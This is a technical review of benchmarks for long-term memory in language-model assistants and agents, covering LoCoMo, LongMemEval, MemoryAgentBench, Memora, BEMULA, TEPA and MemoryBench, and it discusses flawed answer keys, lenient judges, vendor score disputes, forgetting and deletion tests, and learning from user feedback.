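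The same audit tested the judge, GPT-4o mini, with deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions. The judge rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that were on the right topic but wrong. This leniency could matter more than the errors in the answer key. At these rates, a system that answers 70% of the questions correctly would score about 73% if the rest of its answers had specific errors, and about 89% if they were all vague. The 89% is an extreme case, because real systems make both kinds of mistake and the auditors wrote their vague answers to get past the judge. Even so, a change in a system's style of answering could look like a large improvement in its memory.

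*Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder problem with a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two human graders agreed with each other at a rate of 0.90, and the judge agreed with them at rates of 0.80 and 0.82. In some of the disagreements, the judge was right. On the question about Melanie's race, both people followed the faulty answer key and marked "Saturday" wrong, while the judge relied on the conversation and marked it right. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o changed the scores of six Qwen models by between 0.7 and 3.3 points, which is enough to reverse a close ranking.

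### Locomo-Plus and questions that don't look like memory questions

Li and colleagues argue that LoCoMo's usual procedure distorts scores in two ways, one of which is telling the model what type of question is coming, which no user would do. They kept the model and scoring method fixed and compared questions labelled by type with the same questions asked as ordinary conversation. The labels changed the pattern of scores across question types, with the largest gains on temporal and adversarial questions. The adversarial gain makes sense, since warning the model that a question may be a trick strongly hints that it should decline to answer.

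They also object to scoring answers by word overlap. The average reference answer is 5.18 tokens long, and four common overlap measures, including F1, gave their highest scores to models whose answers were about that length. Shorter and longer answers scored lower, so verbose models lost points for their style.

They also wrote new questions that share little wording with the earlier remark needed to answer them. For instance, someone says early in a conversation that they are preparing for an important exam and want to avoid distractions. Much later, they ask whether to start a new television series. A good reply should take the exam into account, but a search for "television series" is unlikely to find the earlier remark. The researchers removed pairs in which the remark and question were too similar in wording or meaning, had people check that the remaining questions depended on the earlier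 remark, and inserted them into LoCoMo's conversations.

| System | LoCoMo, all types | Locomo-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole conversation | 71.8 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 63.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o with A-MEM | 59.6 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o with the best retrieval baseline | 45.3 | 15.6 |

Every system scored far lower on the new questions, including models that were given the entire conversation. Those models didn't need to search, but they still failed to connect the exam with the television series, so search failures can't fully explain the lower scores.

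The scoring may exaggerate the failure. The judge marks a reply as correct if it mentions the earlier remark or adapts to it, so a model could be marked wrong if it took the exam into account and concluded that one episode would do no harm, but didn't say so. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also one of the models tested, and it helped to write the questions. The check with a second judge covered only answers from Qwen models, so it can't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Flash favours answers from Gemini models.

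### When the whole conversation fits in the window

An average LoCoMo conversation is short enough for current models to read in full. Even when a memory system scores well, its underlying model might have done as well or better with the whole conversation in its prompt. A full-context baseline tests this by running the model that way.

Chhikara and colleagues included one when they introduced Mem0, using GPT-4o mini throughout.

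| System | Tokens given to the model | Judge's score | Slowest 5% of answers took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 26,031 | 72.9 | 17.1 s |
| Mem0 with a graph of relationships | 3,616 | 68.4 | 2.6 s |
| Mem0 | 1,764 | 66.9 | 1.4 s |
| Zep | 3,911 | 66.0 | 2.9 s |
| Best retrieval baseline | two passages of 256 | 61.0 | 1.9 s |
| A-MEM | 2,520 | 48.4 | 4.4 s |

Full context was the most accurate, but Mem0 gave the model less than a tenth as much text and answered much faster. For a company with many users, that may well be worth losing six points of accuracy. The times exclude the model calls that build the memory.

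The retrieval baseline was at a disadvantage because it never retrieved more than two passages. The researchers argued that more would cover the whole conversation. That is true of their longest passages, which were 8,192 tokens each, but ten 256-token passages would have covered about a tenth of a conversation, roughly as much text as Mem0 supplied. The result therefore doesn't establish that Mem0 beats ordinary search when both supply the same amount of text.

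The column headings for the paper's scores by question type appear to be mixed up. Mem0's overall score of 66.88 and Zep's 65.99 can be reproduced from those scores only if the column headed "open domain" holds the 841 single-hop questions, "single hop" the 282 multi-hop questions, and "multi-hop" the 96 open-domain questions. If so, Zep's reported lead on open-domain questions, which need outside knowledge, is a lead on single-hop questions, which are simple lookups.

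Giving a model the full conversation doesn't always produce the best score. In the original LoCoMo experiments, GPT-3.5 scored 35.9 with up to 16,000 tokens of conversation and 43.3 with five retrieved notes, because it used long prompts badly. The choice of questions also affects the comparison. In Li and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o scored more than three points higher with the full context than with A-MEM across all of LoCoMo's question types. That lead came from the adversarial questions, which most papers leave out. Without them, the overall scores calculated from the results by type are about 66 for the full context and 67 for A-MEM.

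### The vendors' dispute

Mem0, Zep and Letta, which all sell memory software, argued publicly over LoCoMo in 2025. Zep pointed out that Mem0 had scored below the full-context baseline in Mem0's own evaluation, and argued that a benchmark doesn't test memory hard enough if putting the whole conversation in the prompt works best. Zep also complained that LoCoMo has no questions about changed facts and that some of its questions depend on images. Wu and colleagues, who had no product in the dispute, had already made the same point about changed facts.

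Mem0 and Zep disagreed about Zep's score. Chhikara and colleagues, who work for Mem0, had measured 66%. Zep claimed 84% and later revised this to 75%, while Mem0 recalculated it as 58%, objecting that Zep had counted correct answers to adversarial questions but left those questions out of the total. Letta reported 74% for an agent on GPT-4o mini that did little more than search files containing the conversation, and presented this as evidence that specialized memory software wasn't needed.

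None of these figures comes from a neutral party. But the four scores for one product span 26 points, which suggests that the details of the evaluation matter more than the difference of less than one point that the Mem0 paper reported between Mem0 and Zep. Penfield notes in *Proposal* that each system loads the conversations in its own way and uses its own prompt for answering, and that 56% of the comparisons between systems on single question types were indistinguishable from noise.

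The small error margins in such papers can mislead. Chhikara and colleagues ran each method ten times and report variations of about 0.2 points, but every run used the same questions. If the 1,540 questions were independent, a score near 67% would have a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of questions. The true figure is probably larger, because the questions come from only ten conversations.

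### LongMemEval-S and the scores of late 2026

LongMemEval-S was a harder test for full context when it appeared. GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions when given only the sessions with the evidence, and 61% when given the entire history. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74% to 33%. The evidence-only score is a rough ceiling for what better search could achieve with the same model. With GPT-4o, a memory system could gain up to 26 points over full context. The remaining 13 points were lost to errors of reading or reasoning that better search would not correct.

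Commercial assistants did poorly on a much easier version of LongMemEval. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues had people type short histories of three to six sessions into ChatGPT and Coze, another chat service, and then ask 97 of the questions. GPT-4o scored 92% when it could read each history directly. With the same model, ChatGPT's memory feature scored 58% and Coze's scored 33%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chats went on, while Coze often failed to record things the user had mentioned only in passing.

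Scores have since risen a great deal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LYCHEEMEMORY V2*, report 89.22% on LoCoMo and 92.20% on LongMemEval-S with GPT-4.1 mini. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 90.91% and 95% with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model run locally, but it uses what it calls source-aware grading, so its figures aren't directly comparable with scores based on the answer key alone. Both LoCoMo scores are within a few points of the audit's limit of 93.6% for a perfect system. Differences between the best systems may now reflect the judge and the faulty answer key as much as the systems' memory.

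The models have changed too, so a rise from 67% in 2025 to 89% in 2026 isn't all due to better memory software. Penfield notes that every frontier model can now fit the 115,000 tokens of a LongMemEval-S history in its context window, and calls the benchmark "a better context window test than a memory test". Mem0 similarly distinguishes memory benchmarks, which require a system to store information as it arrives and retrieve it later, from long-context benchmarks, which give the model everything at once. LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S can serve as either, depending on how the tester runs them.

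### Histories too long to read at once

A model whose window holds less than 1.5 million tokens cannot read a whole LongMemEval-M history at once. *MemStrata* passes the model up to 24,000 tokens of retrieved material for each question, which is about 22% of a history in the S version but only 1.6% in the M version. An average LoCoMo conversation would fit within that limit. On a sample of questions from the M version, the paper also tested dense retrieval (plain search by embeddings) with the same model. The two methods got different results on only 15 questions. *MemStrata* was right on nine of these and dense retrieval on six, a split that would often occur by chance. Plain search over a very long record therefore did about as well as a purpose-built system, perhaps because the filler in these histories is so unrelated to the questions.

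*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) introduced BEAM, which has conversations of up to 10 million tokens, written to be coherent throughout instead of assembled from unrelated chats. It covers ten types of question, and a judge gives partial credit by scoring each point in a marking scheme 0, 0.5 or 1. Ordinary models did worse as the conversations grew longer. The same paper presents LIGHT, a memory system that combines retrieved episodes, recent turns and a running set of notes, and reports average improvements of 3.5% to 12.69%. Those gains are modest for a test on which reading the whole conversation is no longer practical. Developers can also overfit to BEAM. *MemStrata* reports results on 300 of BEAM's questions at the million-token length and acknowledges that its earlier experiments had already used the other 400, which left no clean set for confirming the result.

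For histories this long, the most important baseline for a memory system is retrieval. Outscoring a model that gets a truncated history shows only that the system can access the missing text, which a search engine could also do.

*LongMemEval-V2* (2026) has 451 questions about the past work of web agents, which are language models that operate websites. The history consists of trajectories, which are records of what an agent saw and did on each task, rather than conversations. The smaller version has 100 trajectories, which all the questions share, and the larger has around 500 for each question. Histories run from 25 million to 115 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million in the longer version of the original benchmark.

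The questions cover fixed features of the sites, things that change, the steps of a workflow, "gotchas" (local pitfalls) and false premises. A gotcha might be a form that silently discards an entry unless the agent first ticks a box. Knowing about it would save an agent from repeating a mistake, so these questions come closer to testing procedural memory than anything in LoCoMo does. The memory system has to gather the relevant context for each question, much as it would for an agent about to start work. But the test ends when the question is answered, and an agent that can describe the box correctly may still forget to tick it when filling in the form.

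## Facts that change or must be dropped

A memory system should sometimes discard stored information. If a user moves, an assistant that uses the old address can send a delivery to the wrong place. If a user asks the assistant to delete a medical diagnosis, it should remove the record. Search alone solves neither problem because it returns outdated records along with current ones. LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions cover simple changes of fact. Later benchmarks add longer chains of changes, penalties for obsolete answers and explicit requests for deletion.

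### A later fact that contradicts an earlier one

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, built MemoryAgentBench from texts of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens. They split each text into chunks and give a system one chunk at a time, telling it to memorize each one. They ask questions only after the last chunk. Most of the tasks pair one text with many questions, so a tester doesn't have to rebuild the system's memory for every question.

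The 2,071 questions cover four abilities. Accurate retrieval means finding the right passage in documents, chats or novels. Test-time learning means picking up a task from examples in the text, such as sorting a bank's customer messages into 77 categories. Long-range understanding includes summarizing a novel and answering questions about a detective story. Selective forgetting means answering from the newest version of a fact.

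The forgetting questions use pairs of statements, one true and one a false rewriting of it. Hu and colleagues number all the statements and put the rewriting later in the text. Under the instructions, a higher number marks a newer fact, so the rewriting counts as correct. For example, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) discuss the question "What language does Theodor Herzl speak?" in *CMI-Mem*. The true answer is German, but the expected answer is French because the later statement gives French. Harder questions combine facts, for example by asking where someone's spouse died when both the spouse and the place of death may have changed.

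| System | Accurate retrieval | Test-time learning | Long-range understanding | Selective forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, text in its context window | 74.4 | 48.6 | 66.2 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, text in its context window | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o mini with keyword search | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o mini with embedding search | 53.8 | 42.7 | 36.3 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o mini with Zep | 37.5 | 37.5 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
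| GPT-4o mini with Mem0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 |

*Scores are percentages. Where a text exceeds the context window, the model keeps the latest part.*

Search helped GPT-4o mini find single passages but hurt it on questions about a whole novel. Selective forgetting was the weakest ability for nearly every system. GPT-5 mini answered 78% of the simple forgetting questions but only 28% of those that require combining facts, and no other system scored above 7% on the latter.

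Much of the difficulty comes from length. The forgetting scores in the table are for a text of 262,000 tokens. On a text of 6,000 tokens, the reasoning model o4-mini correctly answered every simple question and 80% of the combined ones, but at 32,000 tokens it answered only 61% of the simple questions and 14% of the combined ones.

Mem0 and Zep were also at a disadvantage because, to save money, Hu and colleagues gave them chunks of 4,096 tokens, while the search baselines used chunks of 512 on these questions. The larger chunk could hold a few hundred short numbered facts, and a system that extracts only the important ones will lose many of them.

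### A reply that gives both answers

For most tasks, MemoryAgentBench counts any reply that contains the reference answer as correct. "He spoke German, and later French" would therefore pass, as would a rambling reply that happened to include the right answer. Wang and colleagues warn that the choice of metric substantially affects the rankings, and they use an LLM judge for most tasks instead.

Wang and colleagues rank Mem0 above embedding search, with overall scores of 37.2 and 30.7, whereas Hu and colleagues rank it below, with 21.1 and 37.1. But Wang and colleagues also used a stronger answering model and dropped the combined forgetting questions, so the new judge may not have caused the reversal. The new judge is also not especially strict. It is prompted to be generous to an answer that "touches on the same topic as the gold answer", which encourages the leniency that the LoCoMo audit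 found.

The false facts can also lower the score of a system whose memory works. The answering model may retrieve the statement that Herzl spoke French, reject it because of prior knowledge and answer "German", which is marked wrong. Wang and colleagues excluded the combined questions for this reason. A user's new address wouldn't have this problem, because the model has no prior knowledge of where the user lives.

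### Months of changing plans and tastes

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark that instead simulates ten users who talk to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter. These histories average 155, 615 and 1,991 sessions respectively. Software adds, changes and deletes facts about each user as the sessions go by and keeps an exact record of which facts are current. In the quarter-long histories, an average of 14.8 updates or deletions bear on each question, compared with at most two in LongMemEval.

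Memora has three tasks. In the remembering task, a system might list a user's current errands. In the reasoning task, it might work out how much of a grocery budget is left. In the recommending task, it might suggest a film to someone who used to love Christopher Nolan's work but has grown bored of it.

Each question has two checklists, one of current facts that the reply should include and one of obsolete facts that it should leave out. Three language models vote on each item. Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy, or FAMA, combines the results:

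$$\text{FAMA} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{MPA} - \lambda\,(1-\text{FAA})\bigr), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{forget}}}{N_{\text{presence}} + N_{\text{forget}}}$$

MPA is the share of current facts that the reply includes, and FAA is the share of obsolete facts that it leaves out. $N_{\text{presence}}$ and $N_{\text{forget}}$ are the lengths of the two checklists. If a user has three errands left and has cancelled two others, $\lambda$ is 2/5.

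| Reply | MPA | FAA | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three current errands | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The three current errands and one cancelled | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| All five errands | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Two of the current errands | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A system can't score well by forgetting everything, but the penalty for obsolete facts is mild. Here, each cancelled errand included lowers the score by 0.2, while each missing errand lowers it by 0.33. A system that outputs its entire store, including contradictions, still scores 0.6.

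Even so, scores were low. The figures below are averages over the three lengths of history, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Systems | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models reading the history | 21.9 | 48.2 | 4.1 |
| The same models with extended reasoning | 21.9 | 51.1 | 4.6 |
| Six memory systems | 39.8 | 46.1 | 9.2 |

The memory systems were clearly better at remembering than the models that read the history, even though the memory systems ran on GPT-4o mini and the other models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longer histories didn't fit in those models' context windows. Recommending is easier, since many suggestions are acceptable and a model can guess a user's tastes from whatever text it has.

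As histories grew from a week to a quarter, the average penalty for obsolete facts rose from 18.2 to 29.5 points for the memory systems, out of a combined 300 for the three tasks. For the models without extended reasoning, it fell from 32.6 to 17.8 because they had lost the obsolete facts along with everything else that no longer fitted in the context window, not because their memory had improved.

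The penalty can change which system ranks first. On the monthly histories, MemoryOS and A-MEM included more of the current facts than Nemori, another memory system, but they repeated more obsolete ones. After the penalty, Nemori led with about 90 points out of 300, compared with 84 for MemoryOS and 82 for A-MEM.

Uddin and colleagues also read 75 wrong answers, 25 from the best memory system on each task. On the recommendation task, obsolete memories caused 16 of the 25 errors. But in 50 of the 75 cases, the system had not retrieved everything it needed, so better forgetting of obsolete memories would fix only some of the errors.

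### Deletion on request

In Memora, facts become outdated during the conversation. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user tells an assistant to forget something. Its benchmark, BEMULA, has 135 such requests across 50 long dialogues. A request may cover a single fact, a whole subject, a period of time or a conclusion that the assistant could infer from other facts.

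A system that never stored an address will seem to have forgotten it completely. Xie and colleagues therefore make a control version of each dialogue that is identical except that small talk replaces the request to forget.

| Measure | Version of the dialogue | Example question | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Control | Where do I live? | The address |
| Forgetting | With the request | Where do I live? | That the information isn't available |
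| Attack resistance | With the request | The same question inside a role play or a guessing game | Anything that doesn't reveal the address |
| Preservation | With the request | What is my hobby? | The hobby, which the user never asked to delete |
| Relearning | With the request, then a new address | Where do I live? | The new address |

A system gets credit for forgetting only if it knew the fact in the control version. Preservation works the same way, so a system can't earn credit for a fact that it had never stored. The overall score combines forgetting $F$, attack resistance $A$, preservation $P$ and relearning $L$:

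$$\text{Score} = \sqrt{F \cdot A} \times \sqrt{P \cdot L}$$

The score measures retention only in the control version. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a system that erases everything or nothing scores zero. The results below, in per cent, are for one language model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| System | Retention | Forgetting | Attack resistance | Preservation | Relearning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
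| Full context | 84.4 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 73.3 | 98.2 | 23.1 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.7 | 59.3 | 88.6 | 20.7 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 | 16.1 | 18.7 | 82.7 | 90.4 | 15.0 |
| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 78.9 | 12.4 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 4.9 |

The systems failed in different ways. A plain retrieval baseline stores the deletion request as one more piece of conversation. SimpleMem compresses stretches of dialogue into notes and never edits them. Mem0 can delete records, but when it failed, its answers usually stated the supposedly deleted fact word for word. LangMem, a library for agent memory, deleted too much, including a street address nobody had asked it to remove. With a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem's preservation rose from 20.0 to 74.0 and its score to 31.0, the highest in the study.

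Replacing a fact was much easier than deleting one. On those two models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but attacks often brought back the old one. Tests that check only for the current fact, such as LongMemEval's update questions, would not detect that the old value can still be recovered.

Xie and colleagues also count how many requests a system handles without any mistake. The best system managed two out of 135 (1.5%), and most managed none. This standard is severe because a single fact can require eleven correct replies, including five to attacks and three about unrelated facts. A system that got each reply right 90% of the time would pass only 31% of such requests if its errors were independent. The low scores for forgetting alone are better evidence that the systems don't work.

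Testing deletion through a system's answers can't show whether the data was erased. The full-context system had the highest score with GPT-5.6 Luna, yet it deletes nothing. The address stays in the prompt, and the model follows an instruction not to mention it. This may be enough for a user who is tired of hearing about an old hobby, but not for someone who wants a medical record erased. Confirming erasure would require inspecting the store and any logs and backups.

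### Old facts that are still true

A system could avoid many outdated answers by favouring recent information, but it would then lose old facts that are still correct. HaluMem, a 2025 benchmark, has a history of 109 to 136 sessions for each of 20 users, with each question placed right after the session that makes it answerable. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) took eight of these users and repeated the questions 20, 40, 60 and 80 sessions later.

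Researchers compared a text store with memory in the weights. To build the second, they used self-distillation to train a small set of added weights for each user, with the user's recent history in the teacher's prompt. A third system answers from the weights, checks the answer against the text store and writes a new answer if the store doesn't support it.

| System | First asking | 20 sessions later | 40 | 60 | 80 |
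|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 59.9 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 33.6 | 32.4 |
| Retrieval from a text store | 47.8 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| Weights checked against the store | 66.1 | 56.2 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 48.4 |

*Percentage of answers correct. The number of questions falls from 1,438 to 364, because only early facts can be 80 sessions old.*

Storing information in the weights worked better than retrieval at first but worse after 20 sessions. Testing with only the original questions would have led to choosing the wrong system for a long-term assistant. The performance of models that read the raw dialogue dropped sharply by 40 sessions, once the relevant part had left the context window.

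As the weights lost facts, the model seldom answered that it did not know them. The share of answers that the judge marked as hallucinated rose from 33.0% to 54.7% over 80 sessions. Fang and colleagues tried to slow the loss by retraining the model on its answers to old questions. This raised accuracy after 100 sessions from 27% to 32%, but performance on changed facts collapsed because the retraining also restored outdated values.

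### When an outdated memory is worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm outdated records can do. In the main test, an agent chooses a tool for each of 160 tasks, and a hidden rule determines which tool works. For 40 of the tasks the rule reverses, so a choice that used to succeed now fails.

| Memory | Success rate during the reversal |
|---|---|
| Append-only: keeps every record in use | 0.210 |
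| Overwrites a record after a new success | 0.210 |
| None | 0.309 |
| Clears everything after failures | 0.796 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because it kept recommending the old tool. Overwriting didn't help because it replaces a record only after a new success, and the old record steered the agent away from one. TEPA files each record under a key, such as the type of task, and stops using it when recent results contradict it. It archives these records in case the old rule returns. In a version with real data files, the scores barely changed: 0.203 for append-only memory, 0.298 for no memory and 0.950 for TEPA.

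In both versions, a fixed program made the choices instead of a language model, so that only the memory would differ between runs. Zhou and colleagues reason that memory does net harm when the chance of retrieving an outdated record, multiplied by the chance of following it, exceeds the benefit from records that are still valid. Their test shows that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often a language model would keep following a record after several failures.

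In another test, also without a language model, users' preferences reversed. During the reversal, append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a system with no memory. The best memory system, a version of TEPA that tries out new records before adopting them, did about as well as no memory over the whole stream.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model on MemoryAgentBench's forgetting questions. With 6,000 tokens of text, TEPA and simple overwriting both scored 0.890, while append-only memory scored 0.583. With 262,000 tokens, TEPA scored zero and append-only memory scored 0.350, although these longer tests had at most 100 questions.

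TEPA also depends on correctly identifying which records concern the same thing. In these experiments the keys came from fixed templates, and when Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of them in the tool test, success during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. In conversation, a user may say only that the new flat is closer to work, and the system has to infer that its stored address is out of date.

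## Learning from user feedback in MemoryBench

Users correct how an assistant works as well as what it knows. If an editor calls a draft too technical, for example, the assistant should write its next draft more plainly, even on another subject. Ai and colleagues built MemoryBench to test this kind of learning. A system receives records of past tasks, including users' reactions to the answers, and then attempts new tasks that test its procedural memory (how to do things) as well as its declarative memory (facts).

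### Eleven datasets in four formats

MemoryBench reuses 11 public datasets in English and Chinese from three domains: law, academic work, and an open category that includes stories and everyday questions. Ai and colleagues split some of the datasets by subject and sort the parts into four formats, using 600 tokens as the cutoff between short and long.

| Format | Example tasks | Cases sampled |
|---|---|---|
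| Long input, short output | Answer a question about a long conversation; summarize a legal text | 1,250 |
| Short input, long output | Write a court judgment from the facts of a case; write a story | 713 |
| Long input, long output | Draft a patent or a government document from a detailed brief | 1,178 |
| Short input, short output | Answer a legal question; turn a scientific paper into a news report | 750 |

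The formats are broad. Long inputs average from about 1,000 tokens for some creative writing tasks to 383,000 for the scripts of *The Office*. DialSim, a set of fan-quiz questions about three television series, uses these scripts.

MemoryBench takes up to 250 cases from each dataset, uses four-fifths for training and one-fifth for testing, and merges the datasets within each format. It also repeats the whole test with the datasets grouped by domain. Only training cases receive feedback, so a test case is a new example of a familiar kind of task, such as another paper to report on. A good score would show that a system improves on recurring tasks, but not whether it improves on new kinds of work.

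### The simulated user

Companies that run chat assistants have not released logs of their users' feedback, so MemoryBench uses a language model, Qwen3-32B, to simulate the user. The model's prompt contains a persona, a level of expertise, criteria for judging the answer and, where one exists, a reference answer. It analyses the assistant's reply, then either ends the conversation or writes the user's next message. For LoCoMo and DialSim, software instead compares the answer with the reference and picks a ready-made reaction.

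That next message is verbal feedback. The simulator also produces two kinds of action. Likes and dislikes are explicit judgements, while copying an answer is an implicit signal, because the user does it for another reason and the system has to infer satisfaction from it. For most datasets, a separate prompt rates the user's satisfaction $S$ from 1 to 10, and a formula converts the rating into the probability of a like:

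$$P(\text{like} \mid S) = \frac{c}{1+e^{-1.5(S-7.5)}}$$

Ai and colleagues chose the constant $c$, and a matching constant for dislikes, so that 6.5% of answers receive a like or a dislike and about 86% of these reactions are likes. Both rates come from studies of real users. An answer rated 9 gets a like 7.7% of the time, and an answer rated 3 gets a dislike 13.7% of the time. The simulated user copies long answers four times as often as it likes them and never copies short ones.

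In the off-policy setting, Qwen3-8B answers each training question without memory and exchanges up to three turns with the simulated user. Every system then stores the same dialogues. The exceptions are LoCoMo and DialSim, where each system produces its own dialogues because it can't attempt the questions without first finding the relevant conversation.

In the on-policy setting, the system answers 100 training questions using its current memory, stores the resulting dialogues, takes the whole test, and repeats the cycle. This is closer to real use, where a system's memory affects the answers that users react to. However, some memory systems were too slow to finish in a day, so the main results are off-policy and use only verbal feedback.

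### From one news report to the next

For example, on SciTechNews, the dataset of news reports about scientific papers, Qwen3-8B drafts a report. The simulated user, playing a science journalist or editor, compares the draft with the title and abstract of a published popular article. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a complaint that a report is too technical and lacks social impact. The model then revises its draft, and the dialogue goes into the memory.

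A later test question asks for a report on a different paper. The system searches its memory and adds the entries it finds to the prompt, up to five in most systems. If the editor's complaint is among them, the model could write plainly from the start.

Storing MemoryBench's academic training dialogues in memory mostly did not make the model's reports easier to read. One of the benchmark's measures estimates the US school grade a reader needs, and a grade between 8 and 12 suits a general audience. The reports averaged grade 15.9 without memory, and between 16.1 and 16.9 with A-MEM, Mem0 and four retrieval baselines. Only MemoryOS produced easier reports, at grade 15.0, but their wording overlapped less with the published articles (0.090, compared with 0.122 without memory).

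The memory systems may not be why the reports became harder to read. The simulated editor's comments had the same effect when the model didn't need to retrieve them. Ai and colleagues also had the model answer the same question again with the whole dialogue, including the feedback, in its prompt. Over 1,000 SciTechNews cases, the average reading grade level rose from 14.3 to 15.0.

### Scores by format

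Two of the four retrieval baselines use BM25, a standard formula for ranking text by shared keywords, and the other two compare embeddings. In each pair, one stores every message separately and the other stores whole dialogues. All the systems in the table answer with Qwen3-8B. Ai and colleagues rescale the results on each dataset so that the lowest and highest become the ends of the scale, shown here as 0 and 100, and average them over the test cases.

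| System | Long input, short output | Short input, long output | Long input, long output | Short input, short output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.9 | 75.2 | 64.2 | 73.0 |
| Keyword search, messages | 38.7 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| Keyword search, dialogues | 45.6 | 72.6 | 63.1 | 73.3 |
| Embedding search, messages | 38.4 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 69.2 |
| Embedding search, dialogues | 46.6 | 73.3 | 63.3 | 73.1 |
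| A-MEM | 43.0 | 71.7 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
| Mem0 | unfinished | 73.1 | 59.6 | 67.5 |
| MemoryOS | 37.1 | 74.9 | 48.8 | 74.5 |

No memory system consistently beat plain search over the same records. Embedding search over whole dialogues scored higher than A-MEM in all four formats and higher than Mem0 in the three that Mem0 completed. MemoryOS beat every retrieval baseline on short inputs but came last on long ones, so testing it on only one input length would be misleading.

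The model without memory came first in both long-output formats. With short inputs, it led MemoryOS by only 0.2 points on about 143 test cases, too little to show that memory did harm. With long inputs, MemoryOS scored 15 points lower, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Ai and colleagues suggest that irrelevant memories in the prompt degrade a model's writing. A story or an essay needs few facts from the past, so the extra text offers little benefit.

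The largest gain over the no-memory baseline was 5.7 points, on tasks with long inputs and short outputs. These tasks include LoCoMo and DialSim, where a system needs the right passage to answer. The baseline received only as many of the earliest sessions as fit in its context window, so much of the gain may come from finding facts rather than learning from feedback.

### LoCoMo on its own

According to Ai and colleagues, existing memory systems do beat keyword search on LoCoMo, in line with earlier papers, but their detailed results only partly support this. The main experiment used a sample of 50 LoCoMo test questions, and a separate experiment used all 1,986. The scores below are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

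| System | 50 test questions | All 1,986 questions, before feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, dialogues | 57.3 | 46.5 |
| MemoryOS | 46.0 | 27.2 |
| Keyword search, dialogues | 42.8 | 42.7 |
| A-MEM | 41.5 | 36.7 |
| Keyword search, messages | 38.0 | 32.6 |
| Embedding search, messages | 30.6 | 42.7 |

Embedding search over dialogues scored highest on both the small sample and the full set. On the small sample, MemoryOS beat both kinds of keyword search, while A-MEM beat only one. MemoryOS's three-point lead over the better keyword search could easily be chance, because each score has a standard error of five to seven points. On the full set, keyword search over whole dialogues beat both memory systems, and MemoryOS came last. The experiments differed in more than size, because the memory in the small-sample experiment also held training dialogues from other tasks.

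Feedback did little to improve the systems' scores, which changed by -0.1 to +2.8 points when the systems answered the full set again with information on whether their first answers were right.

MemoryOS did worse still on DialSim, with two correct answers out of 51. Keyword search over dialogues got 18 right, and the model without memory got 15. MemoryOS loaded all 2,347 sessions of *The Office* in half a second. A language model could hardly have read them in that time, so MemoryOS probably stored them without the processing it normally applies to conversations.

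### Feedback stored as facts

Ai and colleagues give two reasons why systems that did well in earlier papers did poorly on MemoryBench. First, developers had tuned them for questions with long inputs and short answers, using special methods to divide, summarize and group conversations. Second, systems such as Mem0 and MemoryOS treat everything they receive as declarative memory. A comment on a bad answer contains a lesson about how to do the task, but a system that extracts facts will record who asked about what instead.

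In one legal test question, for example, prosecutors charge a judge with bribery in the court where the judge works, and the user asks whether this raises a problem of jurisdiction. The reference answer is yes. Mem0 retrieved a note that began "User asked about Chen's meritorious service", and MemoryOS retrieved a dated note that the assistant had analysed joint marital debt. Neither note contains advice on answering legal questions. Keyword search returned whole dialogues about blackmail and death-penalty procedure, which were also irrelevant.

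None of the four systems shown got the question right. Mem0, A-MEM and keyword search all found no problem with jurisdiction, and MemoryOS answered a different question. Keyword search still had the highest score for word overlap, 0.175 compared with 0.111 for Mem0. On this question the metric reflects legal-sounding wording more than legal correctness, so it is weaker evidence that one memory system is better than another.

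The explanation is plausible, but another experiment in the paper suggests it is incomplete. Ai and colleagues stored the training dialogues and asked the same questions again, leaving out LoCoMo and DialSim. The best system in each domain beat the model without memory by only 0.4 points on open tasks, 0.5 on academic tasks and 1.0 on legal tasks. In all three domains, the best system was a retrieval baseline, which keeps the user's comments word for word. A search for an identical question should find the old dialogue easily, so losing the lesson during storage can't be the only problem. The model also barely benefited from having the lesson in its prompt.

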